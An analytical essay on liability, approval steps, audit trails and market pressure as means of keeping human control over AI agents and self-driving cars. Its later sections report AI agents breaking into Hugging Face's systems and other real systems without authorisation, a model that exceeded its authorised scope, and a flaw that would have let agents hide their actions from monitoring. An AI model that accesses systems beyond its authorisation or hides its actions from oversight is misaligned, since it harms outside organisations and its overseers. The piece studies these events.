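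Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its car to count as self-driving must obtain authorisation and take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that result from the system's driving. They must still respond when the car signals them to take over, but have a period in which to do so. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it recover the cost from whoever was at fault.

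The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. This directly addresses the gap between Tesla's advertising and its manual, without requiring a victim to prove that a particular driver believed an advertisement. As of June 2025, the government aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it will work.

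The main arrangements differ as follows:

| | Level 2 in the US | Level 3 in Germany | Authorised self-driving in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's duty while the system is on | Watch the road | Respond to requests and obvious problems | Respond to requests |
| Who usually pays the victim first | The driver's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer |
| When the maker pays | If a victim proves a defect or inadequate warning | If a defect caused the crash | If the insurer recovers the cost from it |

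### Real control and a name on the policy

Liability is most likely to preserve effective control when it falls on someone who can improve the driver's supervision. Drivers can put their phones away, so it makes sense to hold them partly responsible. But only Tesla, not McGee, could redesign Autopilot to stay off after repeated strikeouts. Making the driver bear the whole loss gives the driver a reason to watch the road, but it gives the company less reason to improve monitoring, which costs money and can drive away customers who find it annoying.

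Making the company pay for every crash would not necessarily keep the driver involved either. The company might decide that drivers are unreliable and build a car that does not need them. At Level 3, the driver deliberately gives up control while the system is on, but liability can protect the driver's ability to take it back. International rules give a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself, and the car must be able to stop safely if nobody responds. McGee had less than two seconds to respond, and the car had no such backup.

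Who is held liable also depends on the evidence available. Records of McGee's strikeouts helped the plaintiffs show that Tesla knew about his misuse. Other victims may have less evidence. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such deaths. A company also has less reason to keep detailed records if they mainly help people sue it, so the German requirement to record each change of control is useful.

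Sellers of invoice agents face much the same choice as carmakers. A contract that makes the customer responsible for every payment a clerk approves resembles Level 2, because the seller loses nothing if the clerk approves drafts without reading them. A seller that had to refund wrong payments might stop relying on the clerk at all, just as a carmaker that had to pay for every crash might stop relying on the driver.

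## Whether companies and regulators require approval steps and audit trails

A small wholesaler usually has to accept the contract its software company offers. A bank or a large retailer can negotiate, and it has more people to satisfy. Its auditors look for evidence that no employee can pay a supplier alone, its regulators can fine it, its insurer can refuse a claim, and its customers may ask how it supervises its AI. The manager who buys the software may therefore insist on an approval step that the staff who use the software would prefer to switch off.

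### One change to production software

If a listed American retailer has Claude Code change the program that calculates customers' refunds, a mistake could underpay customers and misstate the company's accounts. US law requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and the auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion on those controls.

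The first control is separation of duties, under which nobody can both make a change and put it into use. With a coding agent, one developer requests the change, the agent submits a pull request, and a second developer approves it. Agents make this rule easier to evade, because a developer who approves an agent's work may be approving a change she requested herself. GitHub prevents this for its Copilot agent by not counting the approval of the person who requested the change. According to Anthropic, the automated review in Claude Code's auto mode also enforces human approval, by default stopping the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

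The retailer can also set approval thresholds, such as one reviewer for the wording of a web page but two for the refund formula, including someone from finance. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how a company can make the agent ask a person before every pull request, or ban an action outright, and leave everything else to automated review. Telling the agent "don't push until I review" is less reliable, because the software shortens long conversations and may drop that message.

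A developer can override some of the company's instructions to the automated reviewer by adding an exception to her own settings, though she can't override an outright ban. Product updates can also remove approval steps. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that actions taken by "mods", small add-on programs, no longer trigger a prompt, even if the user has asked to approve that kind of action. Outright bans and company policy still apply. A retailer that had tested its approval rules in October would need to test them again.

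An audit log should show who asked for a change, what the agent did, and who or what allowed it. On 15 October, Anthropic added the automated reviewer's verdict and the permission mode to the records companies can collect from Claude Code, so companies can distinguish the reviewer's decisions from those of fixed permission rules. An auditor needs this information to find out whether a person was involved.

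Months later, the auditor picks a sample of changes and looks for a request, a test result and an approval by a second person. Auditors often examine about 25 cases of a control that operates many times a day. If all 25 have an approval, the auditor can be 95% confident only that at most about 11% of all changes lack one (1 − 0.05^(1/25)). An approval is also weak evidence that the second person read the code. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warned auditors in a 2013 practice alert that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review was effective.

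### What European law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that codes invoices or writes software usually falls outside them. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life.
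- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

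These duties come close to effective control, but the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. The Act also does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, so companies and regulators still have to work out what "effectively" means.

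The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, a buyer may ask for the features in preparation, but regulators cannot fine it for lacking them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

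Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in some decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. The EU's highest court ruled out another way to avoid Article 22 the same year, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

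The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property or the destruction of personal files, so a wholesaler whose AI agent pays a fraudster cannot use the directive to recover the money.

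The directive gives companies less to gain from using a human reviewer as a moral crumple zone. If a product defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation, although it may be able to recover part of that money from the other person. A software company would therefore still be liable to a patient harmed by its faulty dose recommendation, even if a hospital employee had approved it.

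The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. A company can disclose only the evidence it has, so this rule might tempt it to record less. But a court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging.

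### Finance and health

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated decisions for longer than most regulators, and they seldom require a person to approve each one. Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule has required brokers to use automatic checks that block orders that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. Knight Capital, the firm Gwern uses to argue that traders cannot keep humans involved, paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case under this rule. EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These regulators kept the ability to stop automated trading but gave up on human approval of each order, much as Anthropic and OpenAI later did with coding agents' actions.

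In health care, the US HIPAA security rule requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It does not generally require a person to approve what the software does. A California law that took effect in 2025 goes further by allowing only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

A requirement like California's does not guarantee that the doctor will consider the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that let them sign off on batches. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process and said the process was a way to speed up payment of routine claims. If the figure is right, a doctor approved every refusal without having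 time to read the file.

The requirements ask for records more consistently than for approval:

| Rule | Must a person approve? | Must the company keep records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Rarely, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system | Yes, for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For many significant decisions about people, or on request | It must be able to show that it complied |
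| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No, but withholding evidence counts against it |
| US market access rule | No, automatic limits are enough | Yes |
| HIPAA security rule | No | Yes |
| California's health insurance law | Yes, to refuse treatment | Not the law's main concern |

### Standards, questionnaires and insurance

Many companies send software sellers a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and some ask for certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a list of 243 controls for AI in 2025 with a matching questionnaire. These questionnaires help buyers compare many sellers, but a buyer can't tell from a yes-or-no answer about human approval whether the feature runs by default or goes unused. Anthropic could honestly answer that Claude Code has permission prompts, administrator settings and logs, even though new sessions start with most of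 the prompts off.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. Its controls include keeping event logs, at least while a system is in use. Human oversight appears mostly in the guidance on responsible use. Each organisation decides which controls fit its risks and justifies any it leaves out, and an outside certifier then checks whether it follows its own process. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025 and was still able to remove routine prompts the following year. Certification is therefore weak evidence that a particular approval step works.

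Insurers could do more to require approval steps and audit trails, because they lose money when these controls fail. So far, some have refused to cover AI instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for some policies that protect directors and professional firms. A customer who has a person approve an AI agent's actions gets no extra coverage under such a clause.

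A condition in an insurance policy gives the customer a better incentive than an exclusion does. Many policies against payment fraud pay out only if an employee confirmed a supplier's new bank details by another route, such as calling a known number. This preserves the check that matters most for an invoice agent, and after a loss the insurer has a strong reason to find out whether anyone confirmed the details.

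Insurers sometimes check whether customers have the controls they claim. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, Travelers asked a court to cancel the company's cyber policy. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for access to its systems. The company agreed to give up the policy. A customer that falsely promised human review of payments made by its AI agent could lose its cover in the same way.

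Some newer insurance policies cover AI failures directly. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer that measures performance this way has reason to prefer human review only if that review reduces losses.

### What happened to the enterprise default

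Anthropic at first kept permission prompts as the default for its largest customers, as one would expect if corporate buyers insisted on them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported in March 2026 that an administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone could use it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for smaller plans in August, it left it opt-in for Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change.

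That exception lasted two months at most. Anthropic had extended the default to every plan and cloud provider by 6 October, and the default was still in place in late November. A company that stays on an older version of Claude Code keeps its old default, and an administrator can choose another starting mode or switch auto mode off.

Anthropic made some exceptions for customers with stricter needs. Organisations that use its configuration for health data still start in manual mode, although their staff can switch to auto mode. This default is more cautious than HIPAA requires. In its government product, Anthropic blocks the mode that skips all checks until an administrator allows it. Since 16 October, unattended scripted sessions have also started in manual mode by default. Because no user is present to approve actions, the agent can take only those the company has approved in advance.

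Anthropic's merger of its chat assistant with Cowork, its agent for office work, followed a similar schedule. It began for individual subscribers on 16 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that existing Enterprise customers would get the merged version by default on 16 November. In both cases, large customers got a delay and a way to refuse the change, but no lasting difference in the default.

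This is evidence against strong corporate demand for prompts on every action. It is weaker evidence about approval in general, because Anthropic has not published how many administrators turned auto mode off or added approval rules of their own. Four companies that Anthropic presents as satisfied customers kept people involved at particular points:

| Company | What it uses auto mode for | Where people still decide |
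|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Building and checking price and promotion pages for more than 90 countries | Engineers review the finished pull requests |
| Nuro, which develops self-driving technology | Research agents that run overnight | Engineers review the pull requests in the morning |
| Gusto, which sells business software | Work across several code repositories and unattended jobs | One cloud engineer checks every step on production systems |
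| Garner Health | The default for all 550 employees | One manager's settings hold back messages to other people |

Anthropic chose these customers, and the last two entries in the right-hand column describe individual employees' habits, which may not be company policy. Still, people kept control mainly over work that affects others or is hard to undo, as we would expect if demand preserves control. The Gusto engineer told Anthropic that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

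Nuro's experience shows how corporate caution can lead to selective human approval and then to its removal. Its engineers hated the approval prompts, but its security and legal staff considered skipping them too dangerous. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He abandoned the project when auto mode arrived. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, but he still approves Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. The security and legal staff had objected to having no check at all, and an automated check evidently satisfied them.

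### How many companies require approval

Surveys don't establish a reliable trend. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees reviewed a fifth of the output or less. In mid-2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software, of whom only 15% were considering, testing or using agents that work without human oversight. Both companies sell advice about agents, though not agents themselves.

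TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* gives a much higher figure of 57% for the share of IT leaders who expect to remove people from the loop within a year. Its author works for Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment and AI tools to manage it, and he does not name the research behind the number. The figure also covers only expectations, and "the loop" could mean anything from approving each action to reading a weekly report. The three figures come from different people answering different questions, so the difference between 15% and 57% does not measure change.

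Companies' actions are more informative than their managers' expectations. Internal records from the one software company that He and colleagues studied show that people reviewed a smaller share of the code over time.

### Records and signatures

Audit trails seem likely to outlast approval steps, because most of the rules above require audit trails and a company needs a record more when it stops asking its staff for approval. The manager responsible for Garner Health's software platform said that letting employees build their own automations without audit data would be "very dangerous". Anthropic connected Claude to more compliance tools and added detail to its logs in the same months that it removed approval prompts.

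Vendors can also remove log entries. On 21 October, Anthropic added a log entry for every action that a rule, a safety check or the automated reviewer stopped or questioned. Six days later it removed the entry, without giving a reason in its list of changes. A company that had built a monthly report on it would have had to redo the report. A log may also omit important information. TechRadar's article describes a hypothetical network agent that fixes a fault at four in the morning and makes three other changes while doing so. A person who reads the log the next day assumes that all is well, because the agent's limits didn't require it to flag the extra changes.

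*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) analysed surveys of technology workers and found that software teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee delivered changes more slowly, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work performed better. These are correlations in self-reported data, and cautious companies may require outside approval because their systems are fragile. But the results suggest that review by someone who knows the code is more useful than approval by someone senior.

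In August 2020, for example, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, as the bank's rules required. They wrongly believed that a software setting would keep everything except the interest inside the bank. Citibank found the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank didn't win a ruling entitling it to the money until 2022.

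## Whether developers lose business when their AI acts without permission

Citibank's own money was at risk when three people approved the wrong payment, but an AI developer's customers may lose nothing when the developer's agents harm somebody else. In 2026, agents from at least two developers reached other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. If fear of a bad reputation leads developers to preserve human control, those developers should have lost sales once customers heard about it.

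### The incidents and the developers' responses

In July, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

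OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after a research model gained limited internet access, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that this pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

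OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of all the responses, this one bears most directly on human control, because OpenAI withheld the model for exceeding limits that people had set.

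In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators can find problems that customers cannot. In October, METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

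Senator Josh Hawley also began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reports that that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

### OpenAI's sales after July

OpenAI's reported revenue rose after the incident. In mid-August, The Business Times reported that it was more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both figures are accurate, revenue grew by up to 75% in less than seven weeks.

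Other data make such fast growth hard to believe. The expense-management company Ramp tracks what American businesses on its platform spend on AI. Its economist, Kharazian, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for heavy use, barely grew in August and September. The growth could have come from consumers or from businesses that do not use Ramp. The August figure may also have been out of date, or the two reports may have counted revenue differently.

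Ramp also publishes the share of its business customers that pay each developer:

| Month in 2026 | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that Anthropic widened its lead over OpenAI in August, the first full month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. This is at most a small sign that customers punished OpenAI, because Anthropic had just disclosed incidents of its own and OpenAI narrowed the gap again in September. In October, the largest gain went to a smaller rival, SpaceXAI, whose share rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, attributes that gain to SpaceXAI's coding products and a popular agent, and does not mention the incidents.

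### What the sales figures could hide

Reputation may have affected OpenAI's sales even though they rose, because nobody knows what it would have sold without the incident. If 42% of Ramp's businesses would otherwise have paid OpenAI in September, the incident lost OpenAI customers despite its rising share. OpenAI also began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that month, which probably attracted customers.

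The share of businesses that pay a developer also barely reflects what the largest customers do. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn through Ramp's customers. If a tenth of that 1% left OpenAI, OpenAI's share in the table would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it could lose about 8% of this revenue. Many businesses also pay several developers, so a bank could move its most sensitive work to a rival and still count as an OpenAI customer.

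Long contracts are a less convincing explanation for why customers stayed. Businesses have told Kharazian that their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive and that customers have the stronger negotiating position. He describes discounts but reports no new terms about how developers supervise their agents. His earlier post, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called the cost of switching between the two developers' coding models minimal. Most businesses that wanted to leave OpenAI could therefore have done so by October.

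A better test would compare spending by OpenAI's customers among the organisations it notified with spending by similar customers. If the notified customers later cut their spending more, OpenAI probably lost business because of the incidents. Researchers could also survey companies that changed developers about their reasons. Both methods would miss some customers who thought about leaving, but they would be more informative than total sales.

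According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, Hugging Face asked for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power as compensation, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. OpenAI earns $40 billion a year, or more than $100 million a day, so even full payment would have been a weak deterrent. The request for records may matter more, because without them a victim has to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

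Customers also had a reason not to react. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so a wholesaler whose invoice agent ran on an OpenAI model could reasonably think that OpenAI had broken no promise to it. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave a seller that has cheated *them*. Here the harm fell on outsiders, and markets usually don't penalize sellers for that. The incidents are therefore a weak test of whether reputation gives developers a reason to keep permission prompts. A case in which a coding agent ignored its users' refusals and deleted their files would be a much better test.

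### A pledge dropped and two limits kept

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in a new safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Two days later, Amodei kept another costly commitment by refusing to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude without restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when rivals are close behind, but it still paused some of its riskier training in August 2026. OpenAI was pausing too, so stopping for a few weeks probably did little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position. The old pledge would have mattered most if Anthropic had needed a much longer pause while its rivals continued, and it remains untested whether Anthropic would do that voluntarily.

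Anthropic had more to lose immediately in its dispute with the Department of Defense. Shortly before the break, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only large language model authorised on the department's classified networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's later account in court, in which the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers and in September insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

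In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for each limit. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argues that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He considers current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without people, but he does not rule them out permanently. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the department on making AI more reliable, and that the department declined.

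Amodei said the department threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

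The department thought a private company should not decide which lawful military operations the department could carry out. A federal appeals court later accepted a version of this concern. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary.

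Both sides were therefore defending some kind of human control. Anthropic wanted people to keep deciding whom a weapon attacks, and the department wanted to control a product it had bought. Unlike a permission prompt, which helps the user decide, Anthropic's limits took some decisions away from the user to protect other people, so ordinary customer demand gives a developer little reason to offer such limits.

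Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it on a deal worth up to $200 million. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic could therefore lose more than the value of its own contract. For comparison, Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

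The department had issued separate designations under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August, a California judge ruled that one was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by a 2–1 vote (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). That ruling keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

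In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

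### Whether consumers rewarded Anthropic

On Saturday 28 February, the day OpenAI announced its deal with the US Department of War, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the market-research firm Sensor Tower. Claude's daily US downloads roughly doubled over that Friday and Saturday, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60%. Claude became the most popular free alternative for many people who wanted to leave ChatGPT, and it reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

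The switch helped Anthropic much more than it hurt OpenAI. Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calculates that if 10 million people left, ChatGPT would lose only about 1% of its weekly users. McCarthy, a researcher quoted by the University of Maryland (2026), says that OpenAI's active users were basically flat immediately afterward while Anthropic's went "way up". He thinks the dispute also attracted new people to AI assistants.

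Claude kept much of its gain, at least for a while. The analytics firm Statcounter measures how often people reach websites through each chatbot. TechRadar (2026) reports that Claude's share by this measure more than doubled to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April, so it kept more than four-fifths of the increase. In surveys by the research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, the share of US adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. The surveys began after the boycott started, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and Epoch AI says the increase cannot be linked to any event using this data.

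The effect on business customers is harder to isolate. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic had already risen by 2.8 percentage points in January, before the public break. From January to April, it rose by an average of about five points a month. Anthropic's stand may explain some of that acceleration, but demand for its coding agent was also growing. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market for AI apps was also falling before the boycott, from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

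The consumers who switched were also rewarding a public act of restraint rather than an approval step. They could read about the dispute in the news and switch apps easily. Some probably wanted to protest against the Trump administration or military uses of AI in general. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge a few days earlier, but that did not prevent the surge. Perhaps most new users had not heard of the pledge, which governed training they would never see. Consumers may therefore reward public acts of restraint while overlooking more important safeguards that are harder to observe.

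### Who enforced restraint

Customers visibly rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, but there is much less evidence that they punished either developer for what its agents did. Fear of losing customers may still have influenced the decisions to pause training, since developers can act on that fear even if sales never fall.

Employees could act earlier than customers because they saw the problems first. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, OpenAI postponed its new model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The newspaper also reported that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for OpenAI's product launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

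Staff can push a company towards restraint only while it is willing to listen. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three safety team members who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with a public statement. The dispute does not establish why they were fired, but other employees may now be more reluctant to raise concerns.

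Governments both encouraged and discouraged restraint by developers. Hawley and the Federal Trade Commission pressed developers to be careful, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. But the clearest financial penalty in these cases was the one the government imposed on Anthropic for keeping two limits. A customer that buys as much as the government does can weaken a developer's restraint more directly than thousands of individual subscribers can support it.

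The developers themselves decided to stop training and keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Public attention, their staff and the prospect of regulation probably influenced them, but they also decided when it was safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October.
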